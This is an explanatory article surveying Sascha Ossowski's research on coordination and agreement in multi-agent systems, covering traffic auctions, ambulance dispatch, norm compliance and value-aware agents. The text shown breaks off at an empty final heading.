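# Sascha Ossowski's work on agreement technologies and value-aware multi-agent systems

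## From coordination in agent societies to agreement technologies, 1993 to 2013

Sascha Ossowski is a computer scientist in Madrid who studies how independent programs can coordinate their actions and reach agreements on behalf of people. His biography at University Rey Juan Carlos lists a degree in informatics from the University of Oldenburg in 1993 and a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the Technical University of Madrid in 1997. He is a full professor at Rey Juan Carlos and directs its Centre for Intelligent Information Technologies (CETINIA). He also co-founded the European Association for Multiagent Systems and was the first chair of its board. He has done nearly all of his research with co-authors. It covers a theory of coordination, a European programme on "agreement technologies", applications in traffic and emergency services, and, more recently, programs that take account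 of human values.

### Agents, open systems and norms

In this field, an agent is a program or robot that pursues tasks for a user without constant human direction. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that cooperate or compete, sometimes with people among them. *Environments in multiagent systems* (Weyns, Schumacher and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of an electronic shopping mall, where buyers' agents move between virtual shops and deal with sellers' agents, while other agents handle payment and logistics.

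Suppose someone sends an agent into such a mall to buy a washing machine. The mall's designer wrote none of the programs this agent will meet, and anyone can add another, including a trader who plans to take the money and ship nothing. The mall is therefore an open system, meaning a multi-agent system whose designer does not know in advance which agents will join or how they will behave. It needs norms, which are social or legal rules about what agents may, must or must not do. For example, a seller must ship within three days of payment, and a buyer may return a faulty machine.

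Such rules are easy to write, but getting other people's programs to follow them is harder, and how hard depends on what the designer controls. Ossowski and Omicini's *Coordination knowledge engineering* (2002) starts from closed systems, where one designer writes every agent and can program it to be helpful. The Contract Net Protocol of 1980, in which agents bid for tasks that another agent announces, relies on this control, since bidders offer their services because they were built to. On the open internet, nobody controls how every agent is written, and designers can do little beyond providing basic security.

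In the intermediate case, which matters most for what follows, a designer cannot change the agents but may still control the environment where they interact. The designer can offer a service there, such as an auction, which agents join if it suits their interests. Once an agent has registered, the service can filter or alter any message that breaks its rules. This changes the effects of the agent's actions without changing its reasoning.

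### Structural co-operation

Ossowski left Germany for Madrid on a European Union grant. In the preface to his first book, he recalls spending four years in José Cuena's research group, supervised by Ana García-Serrano. The book, *Co-ordination in Artificial Agent Societies*, came out in December 1998 and contains the substance of his doctoral work, which preceded his work on open systems.

In *From theory to practice in multiagent system design*, Ossowski, García-Serrano and Cuena (1998) address how agents can solve a task jointly without a central coordinator. They assume that the agents are not benevolent and that each deals with the others mainly to advance its own goals. Coordination then has to emerge as the agents adjust to one another, and the designer can only steer that adjustment in a useful direction. They call this mechanism structural co-operation.

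Ossowski and Omicini adopt a definition from organisational science, in which coordination is the management of dependencies between activities. They give the example of an office letter that a secretary writes, an official signs and another employee sends. The official cannot sign the letter until it is written, so the office adds steps to notify the next person and pass the letter along. Software agents must likewise detect dependencies and decide what to do about them. One agent's plan may block another's, or may free something the other needs. Ossowski calls the combination of all the agents' individual plans a multi-plan. Each agent prefers some multi-plans to others, but none can bring one about alone.

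To work out which multi-plan such agents will settle on, the 1998 paper turns to bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, and cites John Nash's classic article of 1950. In Nash's model each party has a fallback, the value it gets if there is no deal. Write *u* for what a party gets from a deal and *d* for its fallback. Nash's solution for two parties A and B is the feasible deal that maximises

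(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>).

In an invented example, two delivery firms, A and B, share the mall's only loading bay. If A unloads first, the morning is worth 6 to A and 2 to B. If B unloads first, it is worth 3 to A and 5 to B. Without a deal, both lorries arrive at nine, block each other and gain nothing, so both fallbacks are 0. The firms can also alternate. Since the two values always add up to 8, the product of their gains is largest when each firm averages 4, which happens if A goes first one morning in three.

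Now the mall's manager wants A to go first every day because A carries frozen food, so the manager forbids B to enter the bay while A needs it. B's lorry can still clog the approach road, so A's fallback rises only to 4, and B's stays at 0. The deal that maximises the new product gives 6 to A and 2 to B, so A goes first every morning. The manager didn't impose this timetable. The agents bargain as before, but B has lost most of its power to threaten. A stricter norm could have produced the same result here by ruling out some deals altogether.

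The approach draws on two traditions that do not fit together easily. The book's chapter *Emergent Co-ordination by Structural Co-operation* (1999) takes its idea of social structure from social science and its formal model from economics. Ossowski and Omicini acknowledge weaknesses in both. A model that represents dependencies directly works well with rough knowledge, but it lacks a sound formal framework to guide an agent's choice. A model built on numerical utilities has that framework, but the numbers are approximations, so the deal with the highest calculated utility may not be the best one in practice. In the loading bay example, the result depends on the values 6, 2 and 4, which somebody had to estimate.

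Ossowski tested the mechanism in one prototype for urban traffic management, which he compared with a centralised design. Cuena seems justified in concluding in the foreword that the book proves such systems feasible, while granting that it deals with a particular class of domains and settings.

A deeper difficulty is that B may have no reason to obey. Two years before the book, *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996) had raised this objection against "social laws" for agents in general. Such laws presuppose a designer with full control. If everyone else obeys, a self-interested agent may do better by breaking the law, and B would gain by driving into the bay anyway. Ossowski later accepted that the objection applied to his own work. In *The Governing Environment* (2006), Schumacher and Ossowski wrote that the book still assumed designers could "hand-wire"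 compliance into the agents, which they cannot do in an open system.

### The governing environment

Michael Schumacher, then at the Swiss university EPFL, and Ossowski proposed moving norms out of the agents and into the environment where they act. Their argument distinguishes subjective coordination, which happens inside an agent when it reasons about what the others will do, from objective coordination, which arranges the setting from outside, for example by determining which channels exist and who may enter. A designer who wants agents to respect a hierarchy could store the organisation chart in every agent, or could lay out the communication channels so that messages can only travel along the lines of the chart. The second method works even with agents that somebody else wrote.

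Systems called electronic institutions already did part of the job. They assign each agent a governor, a go-between program through which all its messages pass and which holds it to the institution's rules. Schumacher and Ossowski object that one governor per agent is a heavy computational burden. Governors also deal only with communication, and agents do other things that need rules. In their alternative, the environment reacts to events directly. An event might be a message, an arrival, the expiry of a time limit or an attempt to use a resource, and a law attaches a reaction to it. They give examples:

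- encrypt everything that agents of a certain type send;
- when a space holds too many agents, move newcomers to another one;
- when an agent's time is up, withdraw its access to a service;
- record every event in a log.

In the shopping mall, a law of this kind could hold the buyer's payment until the courier reports delivery, so no one would need to persuade a dishonest seller to act honestly.

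The paper proposes an approach and a taxonomy of laws but reports no measurements, so its claim that the approach would "dramatically" simplify the design of open systems is a forecast. The conclusion acknowledges a strong condition, that agents must have no access to the environment except through the infrastructure. This is realistic for messages and accounts in a virtual mall, but not for deliveries by lorry. The infrastructure can freeze a payment under a law, but it cannot deliver the goods. For actions outside the infrastructure's control, the parties need to make promises to each other and have some reason to believe them.

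### From coordination to agreement

Over the next few years, Ossowski's emphasis shifted to agreement between programs, as reflected in the subtitle of *Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems*, "Towards a Technology of Agreement" (Ossowski, 2008). A companion paper, *Coordination and Agreement in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ossowski, 2008), noted that researchers still disagreed about the key elements of coordination models. A later article with the same subtitle as the first paper, *Organisational Structures in Next-Generation Distributed Systems*, describes the aim as coordination based on agreement between computational entities. It uses two examples to show how techniques from the study of organisations can help, and adds that autonomous agents may eventually have to reorganise themselves.

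*Agreement Computing*, a short paper by Sierra, Botti and Ossowski from March 2011, gives the clearest account of what an agreement between programs would be. Ordinary software already depends on agreements, they observe, but people make them beforehand. Programmers share an understanding of what a variable or a loop is, and project leaders and programmers write down how the parts of a system will fit together. In an open system, no one has agreed beforehand how the parts will fit together, so the programs have to produce the agreement themselves, as an explicit description of how two independent pieces of code will interact, and then carry it out.

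They compare "agreement-checking" to type-checking, which catches errors such as passing a word to a procedure that needs a number. Agreement-checking would test, while the programs run, whether an interaction satisfies what the two sides agreed.

The name "agreement technologies" is older than these papers. Ossowski traces it to conversations that Michael Wooldridge had at a 2004 conference on autonomous agents, in *Agreement Technologies*, the book Ossowski edited at the end of the European programme. Nicholas Jennings used the name as the title of a keynote talk in 2005, and in 2007 Carles Sierra defined five key areas of the field for a large Spanish research project. Ossowski then chaired COST Action IC0801, a network of about 200 researchers from 25 European countries that ran from October 2008 to October 2012. COST is a European body that pays for cooperation between researchers, while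 national funds pay for the research itself. The Action's whole budget was €433,281, so it is best judged as a network.

### One purchase through five layers

Sierra's five areas became the Action's working groups. They are easiest to understand as layers of a single agreement, which the washing machine example can illustrate.

**Semantics.** The buyer's agent uses "delivery" to mean carrying the machine to the third floor, while the seller's catalogue uses it to mean dropping the machine at the kerb. Each program relies on an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, and the two must be aligned before any promise has a definite content. The programs could mine background knowledge for likely matches or negotiate over the meaning of the terms. Sierra and colleagues wrote in 2011 that no scalable solution existed, and that the web held too many ontologies, some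 of them huge, for people to align them all by hand.

**Norms.** The two agents also have to settle which rules govern the sale, such as the mall's returns policy and consumer law. Rules can conflict, and someone has to decide how they apply, for example whether a scratched door counts as a fault. An agent that enters many malls must adapt to each one's norms. Sierra and colleagues point out that most programming methods of the time assumed an unchanging environment.

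**Organisations.** The purchase needs a seller, a courier and a plumber to act in the right order. Business software had languages for describing such workflows, but a person fixed the workflow in advance, outside the participating programs. In an open system the courier may drop out on Friday, so the agreement also has to cover who does what. Sierra and colleagues call it an unsolved question how programs could generate a suitable organisation while running.

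**Argumentation and negotiation.** The agents cannot inspect each other's code, so they can only reach terms by bargaining. The seller's agent offers Saturday for €20 extra or Monday free of charge. Argumentation adds reasons to the offers. If the buyer's agent says that its user works until six on weekdays, the seller's agent can propose Monday evening, an option they would probably have missed by haggling over the €20.

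**Trust.** An agent may break a signed agreement when it has something to gain. Trust models summarise how a partner has kept earlier agreements, and reputation among other agents helps when there is no shared history. If a seller has only ever sold kettles, its record has to be interpreted by how similar those sales are to the current one. Ossowski (2013) lists this problem and misunderstandings among the open topics for the trust group in *Agreement Technologies*, the slides of a talk in Oxford that share the book's title. When a machine is left at the kerb, the seller may be unreliable, or the two sides may only have understood "delivery" differently, which is again a problem of semantics.

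According to the same slides, the more norms a system can enforce, the less its members need to trust one another, but enforcement takes resources. A mall might sensibly hold payments for washing machines but not for tea towels. Enforcement by the governing environment is therefore only one instrument among several, worth using where cheating would cause large losses and the infrastructure can detect it.

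### What the programme delivered

The Action did very well against its own targets. It had committed to funding 15 research visits and funded 94. The visits lasted 30 days on average, and early-career researchers made most of them. More than 400 students attended the Action's training schools, and its members produced 190 joint publications. The first international conference on agreement technologies, held in Dubrovnik in October 2012, drew 71 submissions and about 80 people, and a second was due in Beijing the following summer.

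The Action's most lasting product is probably the book, which appeared in January 2013 with 37 chapters by more than 90 of its members. It covers philosophy of law and cognitive science as well as computing. Eight chapters describe applications, including a call centre, freight transport, a market for water rights and ambulance coordination. The freight chapter has a section on each of the five layers, and another of the eight presents a framework that combines negotiation, norms and trust.

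These visits and publications are good evidence that a research community worked together across borders, but not that agents from unrelated makers could meet, agree on terms and keep to them. Wooldridge wrote in his foreword, dated July 2012, that researchers were "still quite some way from realising the dream" of computers with human social skills. In the opening chapter of *Agreement Technologies*, Ossowski, Sierra and Botti argue that programs' ability to forge and execute agreements while running will become increasingly important, but they describe the technologies for it as still "in the sandbox". Agreement-checking, the part of the vision that would have changed everyday programming most, remained an analogy with type-checking. The 2011 paper sets out the research it would require but presents no working version.

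## Coordination in traffic, emergency services and energy, 2004 to 2024

Much of Ossowski's applied work concerns traffic, where thousands of people compete for the same roads and nobody can direct them all. The studies of road junctions, car charging and ambulances described below are all simulations. The ambulance study used records of real patients, but none of the papers reports that a system went into service.

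The earliest systems advised people in control rooms. Vasirani and Ossowski (2012), in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, describe InTRYS, a decision-support system that Ossowski and two colleagues had published in 2002. It helped operators manage an urban motorway network, with a separate agent for each area where traffic engineers knew problems tended to arise. The system could discuss the causes of a jam with the operators, put together a consistent set of messages for drivers and simulate their likely effect. In a related system, TRYSA2, the agents coordinated their signal plans by structural co-operation, the mechanism from Ossowski's doctoral work. The paper does not report how well either system performed.

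Such systems treat traffic as a flow because they cannot address individual cars. Driverless cars would change that, since each would have an agent that can negotiate.

### Auctioning the right to cross a junction

In 2008 Dresner and Stone described a junction for driverless cars that is controlled by a program, the intersection manager, instead of traffic lights. As a car approaches, its agent tells the manager when and how fast the car will arrive, in which lane, and whether it will turn. The manager divides the junction into small squares and time into short steps, then works out which squares the car will occupy at each step. If no other car has reserved those squares for those times, the car gets a reservation and must keep to it. Otherwise its agent asks again later.

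Like the governing environment that Ossowski had proposed with Schumacher, the manager needs no information about how the cars' agents reason. But the manager relies on every car keeping to its reservation.

Dresner and Stone's manager serves requests in the order they arrive. In simulations with balanced traffic, this drastically reduced delays compared with traffic lights. But if a car turning left sends its request first, it can hold up five others whose paths it crosses, even though those five could all go at once. The rule also doesn't account for how much each person's time matters, which Matteo Vasirani and Ossowski set out to change. Ossowski had supervised Vasirani's doctoral thesis on market-based traffic coordination, *Vehicle-centric coordination for urban road traffic management* (2009).

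In their version, cars bid for reservations in a combinatorial auction, which is an auction for bundles. A car can't cross with only part of a reservation, so its agent offers one sum for all the squares and times it needs. The manager collects bids for one second, then spends another second searching for the compatible set with the highest total value. The winners pay what they bid, and the losers slow down and try again.

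One second is too short to guarantee finding the best set, so Vasirani and Ossowski compared their search method's one-second results with those from a 100-second run. The one-second result was within 5% of the 100-second result at least 96% of the time.

A car might also win a reservation while stuck behind a car without one. To prevent lasting deadlocks, the manager uses a rule from Dresner and Stone. After refusing a car's request, it ignores requests from farther back in the same lane until it grants one in that lane. According to Vasirani and Ossowski, this also ensures that the manager cannot refuse a low bidder forever.

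The payment rule is a weaker point. Because winners pay their own bids, an agent can gain by bidding less than the crossing is worth to its user. A payment method that removes this incentive exists, but it takes too much computation for a live junction. Vasirani and Ossowski argue that low bids would only reduce the manager's revenue. That argument seems incomplete, because if some agents understate their value more than others, the crossing may go to someone who values it less, which the auction was meant to prevent.

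The simulation covered half an hour at one junction, with between 29 and 832 cars. Most bids were around €1, while a few test cars had between 10 cents and €100 to spend. High bidders usually lost about 30% less time than low bidders. Above about €10, extra money made little difference because a car still had to wait for the one in front.

In light traffic the auction did about as well as first come, first served, but in heavy traffic it noticeably increased the average delay across all drivers, and the manager rejected up to four times as many requests. The auction maximises the value of the accepted bids, which may mean letting fewer cars through. For example, if one car bids 300 cents and blocks three that bid 90 cents each, the three must wait because their bids total only 270 cents.

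### Competing prices across a city

Vasirani and Ossowski's remedy was to send fewer cars to crowded junctions. Each manager sets a minimum price for every road leading into its junction and keeps adjusting it:

new price = *p* + *p* × *z*/*s*

Here *p* is the current price and *s* is the number of cars the manager aims to serve from that road. The excess demand *z* is the number of cars that want to cross minus *s*. Suppose *p* is 2 and *s* is 10. If 15 cars want to cross, *z* is 5 and the price rises to 2 + 2 × 5/10 = 3. If only 5 want to cross, *z* is −5 and the price falls from 2 to 1.

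A road carries the most traffic at a certain density of cars, and beyond that density the flow drops. Vasirani and Ossowski set the target *s* at half that density so that prices start to divert cars before a jam forms.

Because the formula multiplies the old price, a price of zero can never rise, yet they give both the starting price and the minimum price as zero. Prices did move in their simulations, so the program presumably started from a small positive price.

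In the combined system, prices influence the choice of route and auctions decide which car crosses a junction first. Each car's agent has a maximum bid and takes the shortest route on which no junction's minimum price exceeds that bid. The test used a simplified map of Madrid's main roads, with more than 11,000 cars setting out within 50 minutes to travel between seven points outside the city.

Here the loss at a single junction turned into a gain. Compared with first come, first served, average travel time fell for 30 of the 42 combinations of origin and destination. On one of the busiest, it fell from 56 minutes to 22. The worst result was an increase from just under 10 minutes to 12.5. Higher bids still meant shorter delays, with cars bidding between 150 and 200 cents delayed about half as long as those bidding under 50.

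The overall gain came from the prices, which spread the traffic out. When Vasirani and Ossowski used the prices without the auctions, average travel times were slightly lower than with both, because the auctions slowed traffic a little overall by giving some drivers priority.

The comparison also overstates the benefit of prices. Under first come, first served, every simulated car took the route that would be shortest on empty roads, even when that route was jammed. Real drivers with live traffic information would avoid some of those jams without paying anything. The simulation gives good evidence that prices can spread traffic across a network, but it does not measure how much better they are than free information.

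### What Spanish law would require

In *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies*, Santos, Fernández and colleagues (2020) examined whether a city could install such junctions, an exercise they call "legal science fiction". Three of the six authors, including Ossowski, came from the university's computing centre and the other three from its law faculty.

In their method, the designers first describe in plain language everything the system does that might concern the law. Legal experts then compare each item with existing rules. Where the two conflict, the team proposes a change to the system, the law or both. If the system infringes a fundamental right, changing the law may not be feasible, and the designers have to change the system.

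Santos and colleagues applied this to eight facts about the auctioned junctions. They had no objection to three: cars must request a slot, sealed bids decide who gets it, and the operator may make a profit under a private concession. Two would need new legislation, because Spanish traffic law did not cover fully autonomous cars or intersection managers. The other three required changes to the system.

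The most important issue is free access. Roads are public property under Spanish law, and the paper treats driving on them as part of freedom of movement. A junction with a minimum price shuts out anyone who cannot pay it. The paper therefore proposes letting a car through free once it has waited for a set time. The manager would tell drivers the waiting time so they could choose between paying and waiting.

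They are inconsistent about when the law requires free passage. Their legal discussion treats it as necessary where no alternative route exists, but their list of repairs includes it without that condition. If the condition applies, a city could charge at every junction on its fast roads as long as a slow alternative route remained free.

The lack of a maximum price is another problem. If 15 cars keep arriving at a junction meant for 10, the formula raises the price by half each time, from 2 to 3, then 4.5, then 6.75. Public authorities have the power to set a maximum, so Santos and colleagues propose a cap. Once the price reaches it, the manager could temporarily close the junction to new reservations. They also see a conflict with public bodies' duty to cooperate, because each manager sets its prices alone and prices may rise across a whole district. They again suggest a cap.

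These repairs could weaken the mechanism. High prices divert traffic, and a cap limits them just when the roads are fullest. A driver who knows that free passage comes after two minutes also has less reason to bid. Closing a junction can conflict with the promise to let waiting cars through, so someone would have to decide which rule takes precedence. Santos and colleagues leave implementing and testing the changes to future work, so the Madrid results apply only to the version that they found unlawful.

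### Is it fair to sell priority?

Free passage after a wait guarantees that everyone can cross, but poorer drivers would still do more of the waiting. Vasirani and Ossowski raise this objection in a footnote and reply that "rich" drivers would contribute much more to maintaining and extending the roads.

That defence depends on where the money goes. Santos and colleagues consider both a non-profit public operator and a private company with a concession. Under the Spanish case law they cite, the tolls from a concession belong to the company. In that case, poorer drivers would wait longer and might get little in return beyond the junction itself.

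The auction also rests on the assumption that people who value their time more will pay more. A cleaner who could lose a job by arriving late may bid 50 cents, while a consultant on the way to lunch bids €5. The consultant would win, though the cleaner has more to lose.

Santos and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does not discriminate, because it builds no profiles of its users and Spanish courts have accepted tolls that differ between drivers. They may well be right legally, but an auction still favours bidders with more money, even if it uses no information about them. They mention possible discounts for low incomes, shared cars, low emissions and disabled drivers. An income discount would address the advantage of richer drivers most directly, but the manager would then need personal information about drivers, and Santos and colleagues had counted the absence of such information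 in the algorithm's favour.

Vasirani and Ossowski tried a different compromise for charging electric cars. If every plug-in car in a neighbourhood charged at full power, the local grid could become unstable, so a substation has to divide a limited supply. In *Lottery-based Resource Allocation for Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2012), each car issues lottery tickets, and the substation's agent divides the power in proportion to the value of each car's tickets, without holding a draw. If three cars hold tickets worth 1, 1 and 2, and 12 kilowatts are available, they get 3, 3 and 6 kilowatts.

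A car that needs power more urgently can overstate the value of its tickets, and the substation accepts this for a time. If too many cars do it at once, a penalty reduces their shares. Every car still gets some power throughout, whereas the auctioned junctions offered no comparable guarantee.

In simulations with 10 to 30 cars, owners were 10 to 40 cents a day better off than under an equal split, or up to about €140 a year. The benefits were less equal than under an equal split but more equal than when the highest bidder took everything. A longer article, *A proportional share allocation mechanism for coordination of plug-in electric vehicle charging* (2013), followed with the same aim of balancing efficiency and fairness. Several cars can charge slowly at once but cannot occupy the same square of a junction, so power is easier to share.

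### Sending ambulances in Madrid

The junction auctions had no exception for emergencies, so an ambulance would have had to bid like any other vehicle. Santos and colleagues want emergency vehicles to cross first and free of charge. Ossowski had already worked with Holger Billhardt and others on how to decide which ambulance to send and where the other ambulances should wait.

In *Dynamic Coordination of Ambulances for Emergency Medical Assistance Services* (2014), Billhardt, Lujak and colleagues studied SUMMA112, the emergency medical service of the Madrid region, where one of them worked. The service handled the most severe cases in the order the calls came in, sending the closest available ambulance with advanced life support to each. It did not normally change an assignment afterwards, and ambulances returned to fixed bases between missions.

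Keeping an ambulance on its first assignment can waste time. In an invented example, ambulance A is 5 minutes from a patient and ambulance B is 6 minutes away, so A sets off. Then a second patient calls, 3 minutes from A but 15 from B. If A continues to the first patient, B must go to the second, and the two journeys take 20 minutes in total. If B goes to the first patient and A to the second, the total is 9 minutes. The first patient waits one minute longer and the second waits 12 minutes less.

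The proposed system recalculates the assignments whenever a new patient calls or an ambulance becomes free. It does this through a simulated auction, in which no money changes hands. The program bids on each patient's behalf for the closest ambulance, and the size of the bid depends on how much worse the next best would be. In the example, A is the closest ambulance to both patients. The first would wait 1 minute longer for B and the second 12 minutes longer, so the second patient wins A. The program then adds the winning bid to A's price, which makes B the better choice for the first patient.

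To position idle ambulances, the program divides the region into areas by assigning each point to the nearest ambulance. It then moves each ambulance towards the centre of its area, giving more weight to places where emergencies are likely at that hour and on that day of the week. Moving the ambulances changes the areas, so the program repeats the process, 50 times in the tests. The result is an approximate waiting place for each ambulance, and the crew chooses where to park.

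Billhardt and colleagues simulated ten days from 2009, including the busiest and quietest of the year, using SUMMA112's records of 1,609 severely ill patients. The simulation used 29 ambulances, as the real service did. With both methods, the average arrival time fell by about 16%, from 11 minutes 45 seconds to 9 minutes 54 seconds. The share of patients reached within 14 minutes rose from 72% to 84%. SUMMA112's managers considered an improvement of this size very significant.

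Most of the reduction came from better waiting places, which on their own reduced the average to 10 minutes 4 seconds. Reassignment alone affected only 168 patients and saved them an average of 1 minute 16 seconds. Reassignment matters more when the service is overloaded. On an artificial day that combined the patients of four real ones, it changed the arrival time for 562 of 703 patients and reduced their average wait from almost 21 minutes to under 14.

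Reassigning ambulances can also lengthen the wait for someone who has not called yet. On one of the ten days, a reassignment moved an ambulance away shortly before a nearby patient needed it, and that patient waited 33 minutes instead of 14.

These results are more convincing than those for the junctions, because the patients were real and the comparison was with the service's actual rules. The simulation ignored traffic, but its travel times were similar to those SUMMA112 observed. The forecasts of where emergencies would occur drew on data for the whole of 2009, including the ten test days, which may have helped the new method slightly.

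The main drawback is that each ambulance drove about 300 kilometres a day instead of 96, because idle vehicles kept moving to better positions. Billhardt and colleagues leave it to politicians to decide whether faster help justifies the cost, and note that the usual alternative, buying more ambulances, may cost more. Reassignment alone added no distance, so a service could adopt it without facing that choice.

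At night, hospitals often rely on standby teams who come in when called, so even a fast ambulance may bring its patient to a hospital with no surgeon on site. In *Optimizing emergency medical assistance coordination in after-hours urgent surgery patients*, Lujak, Billhardt and Ossowski extended the problem to coordinating ambulances with hospitals for urgent surgery.

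## Agents that take account of norms and values, 2010 to 2026

A governing environment can block a forbidden message, but an agent can break most rules, such as a speed limit or a shipping deadline, if it accepts the risk of punishment. Ossowski worked with Moser Fagundes and others on agents that decide whether to obey such rules. His later work, much of it with Andrés Holgado-Sánchez, is about choices that rules leave open and that an agent has to make based on human values.

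### When breaking a rule pays

Fagundes and Ossowski used the Markov decision process, a standard model of how an agent makes decisions step by step. It consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. These chances depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and the best policy earns the highest total reward on average.

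The mall's manager had forbidden firm B's lorry to enter the loading bay while firm A needed it. If B would save €30 by driving in anyway, and the manager catches offenders with probability *p* and fines them €100, B's expected fine is €100 × *p*. Breaking the rule therefore pays whenever *p* is below 0.3.

Some punishments also limit what an agent can do afterwards. *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010) models these by adding a copy of the agent's decision process for each rule it might break. The copy describes the world after the agent has been caught. B's copy, for example, might lack the action "enter the bay" for the rest of the day. If B drives in, it moves to the copy with probability *p* and otherwise stays in the original process. If the ban costs B another €100 in missed deliveries, the total loss is €200, and breaking the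 rule pays only when *p* is below 0.15.

Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2016), in *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes*, developed a fuller framework that represents obligations and prohibitions as penalties attached to states and as limits on which states an agent can reach. It also includes the probability that the enforcer detects a violation. To measure how much an agent loses by complying, they used one agent that always complies and another that complies only out of self-interest. In simulations, they varied the penalties and the chance of detection.

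In *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (2014), Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi simulated ten agents travelling along one-way lanes. The agents could not see one another, so those going the wrong way could obstruct the others. Monitoring costs rose steeply with the probability of detecting violations. Fines covered the cost of enforcement up to a detection probability of about 9%, and the surplus was largest at 3%. But with so little risk of detection, selfish agents might break the rule so often that it no longer kept traffic in order. An authority funded by fines therefore has a financial reason to tolerate violations.

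### Rules that leave room for choice

In these models, a state either violates a norm or does not. Legislation is often less definite, because it can state that an official "may" do something or use a term that somebody has to interpret.

*Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024), which Ossowski co-wrote, presents s(LAW), a system that expresses legislation as a logic program, a set of rules from which a computer can draw conclusions. The system also explains its conclusions in terms people can understand. The test case was the admission of pupils to schools in the Madrid region.

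Suppose a school may award an applicant one extra point at its discretion. The program can work out what follows with and without the point. If the child gets a place only with it, the parents can see that the school's choice decided the outcome. The program doesn't determine how the school should use its discretion. The school needs some view of what matters, such as equality or keeping siblings together, to decide that.

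### Fairness at every step

A value-aware agent has an explicit representation of human values and can reason with and about them. An obvious way to build one is to score each state for a value, such as fairness, and have the agent seek the highest average score, but the agent may then choose a plan that scores very badly on one day. Suppose one plan for distributing water scores 1, 1, 0.3 and 1 for fairness over four days, while another scores 0.8 every day. The agent would choose the first because its average is higher, at 0.825, although some people go short on the third day.

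Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2023), in *On Admissible Behaviours for Goal-Oriented Decision-Making of Value-Aware Agents*, dealt with this by restricting how an agent may pursue its goal. An admissible behaviour is a condition that a whole sequence of actions must meet, even if its average is good. The strictest version requires the agent to choose the action that leads to the fairest next state at every step. They had in mind water distribution during droughts, where they say the law requires fairness at all times.

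Their fairness measures followed the Pigou-Dalton principle, so moving water from someone with more to someone with less improved the score. With those measures, the strict test also selected the plans with the best overall fairness, but this does not hold in general.

*Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2024) showed how the strict test can backfire. In the paper's simulation, a tanker carrying up to 60,000 litres supplies four villages with 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 inhabitants. The fairness score is 1 minus the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, applied to the water available per person. A score of 1 means everyone has the same amount.

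Under the strict test, the tanker never visited the smallest village, even though that village started with no water. Deliveries came in multiples of 15,000 litres, so even the smallest delivery would have given each of the 25 inhabitants 600 litres. This would have made the distribution less equal for a few hours, until the village used up the water, and the strict test covers only the next step.

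Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore relaxed it in two ways:

- The agent may choose any action whose next state scores within a margin ε of the fairest one available.
- The agent must keep the score of every state above a floor τ.

With a margin of 0.1, a policy the program learned by trial and error raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.84. Adding a floor of 0.7 lowered the average to 0.81 but kept the score above the floor throughout the run and brought water to all four villages.

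The evidence for the floor is less clear in their larger test, which used 1,000 random starting points. Both policies fell below the floor about 5.6% of the time, though some violations are unavoidable when a run starts too low. A policy trained without either limit fell below it 3.65% of the time and had a higher average score. The policy trained with the floor did best only when the researchers cut the margin to 0.01 without retraining. It then fell below the floor 3.56% of the time, compared with at least 18% for the other two learned policies.

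A bigger problem is that a floor on the Gini score cannot guarantee people enough water for their basic needs, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue every plan should provide. If the 25 villagers had no water and the other 2,310 people had equal amounts, the score would still be about 0.99. A minimum number of litres per person would protect the villagers. Both are reasonable ways to measure fairness, so the choice between them matters a great deal.

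### Turning values into numbers

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) set out a general model for this step, building on their 2025 framework. The model starts with labels for the relevant values, such as "efficiency" and "sustainability". Each label needs an alignment function, which scores how far an option promotes that value. Together, these functions form the grounding, which gives each label a computable meaning in a particular domain. An agent's value system is its ranking of the options, which depends on how much weight it gives each value.

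They illustrate the model with a driver choosing between two routes. The city-centre route is a little quicker than the motorway but uses much more fuel because of congestion. All the scores are negative because they represent costs, so the score closest to zero is best. This driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability. The last column below shows the result of measuring fuel in a unit twice as large, which halves the sustainability scores.

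| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 | Total with sustainability halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −4.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −4.8 |

With the original scores, the motorway ranks above the city route because its advantage in fuel outweighs its small disadvantage in time, even though the driver considers time more important.

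With the halved scores, the city route wins, although neither the roads nor the driver's stated priorities have changed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result depends on the units. The weights set how many minutes count as much as a litre of fuel, so "twice as important" has no definite meaning until the units are fixed. For their road simulation, they put the scores on similar scales by dividing each kind of score by that of the worst-scoring path. This is sensible, but the meaning of the weights then depends on which paths are on the map.

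For decisions in several steps, the model uses a Markov decision process with a separate reward for each value. A journey's efficiency and sustainability scores are each the sum of the scores for its road segments. The model does not represent norms explicitly, but their effects can enter through the probabilities of moving between states, as with the chance that B's lorry gets caught.

Adding up the steps again lets good ones outweigh a very bad one, which is the problem that admissible behaviours were meant to solve. A designer could penalise very bad steps heavily, but would first have to know which ones to rule out.

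### Do only outcomes matter?

The model ranks options by their results, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for absolute duties or virtues. Suppose the driver has promised the residents of a street not to use it as a short cut. A designer could add "keeping promises" as a third value with its own score, but then a large enough saving in time would justify breaking the promise, which many people would say misses the point of a promise.

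They reply that they are not trying to reproduce how people reason. They cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral judgements come mostly from quick intuitions, and suggest that a model based on outcomes may still represent people's conclusions well enough for an artificial agent to use. They plan to test this hypothesis in real settings. It seems more plausible for choosing a route than for decisions where people think certain acts are wrong whatever the result.

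### Can one value make up for another?

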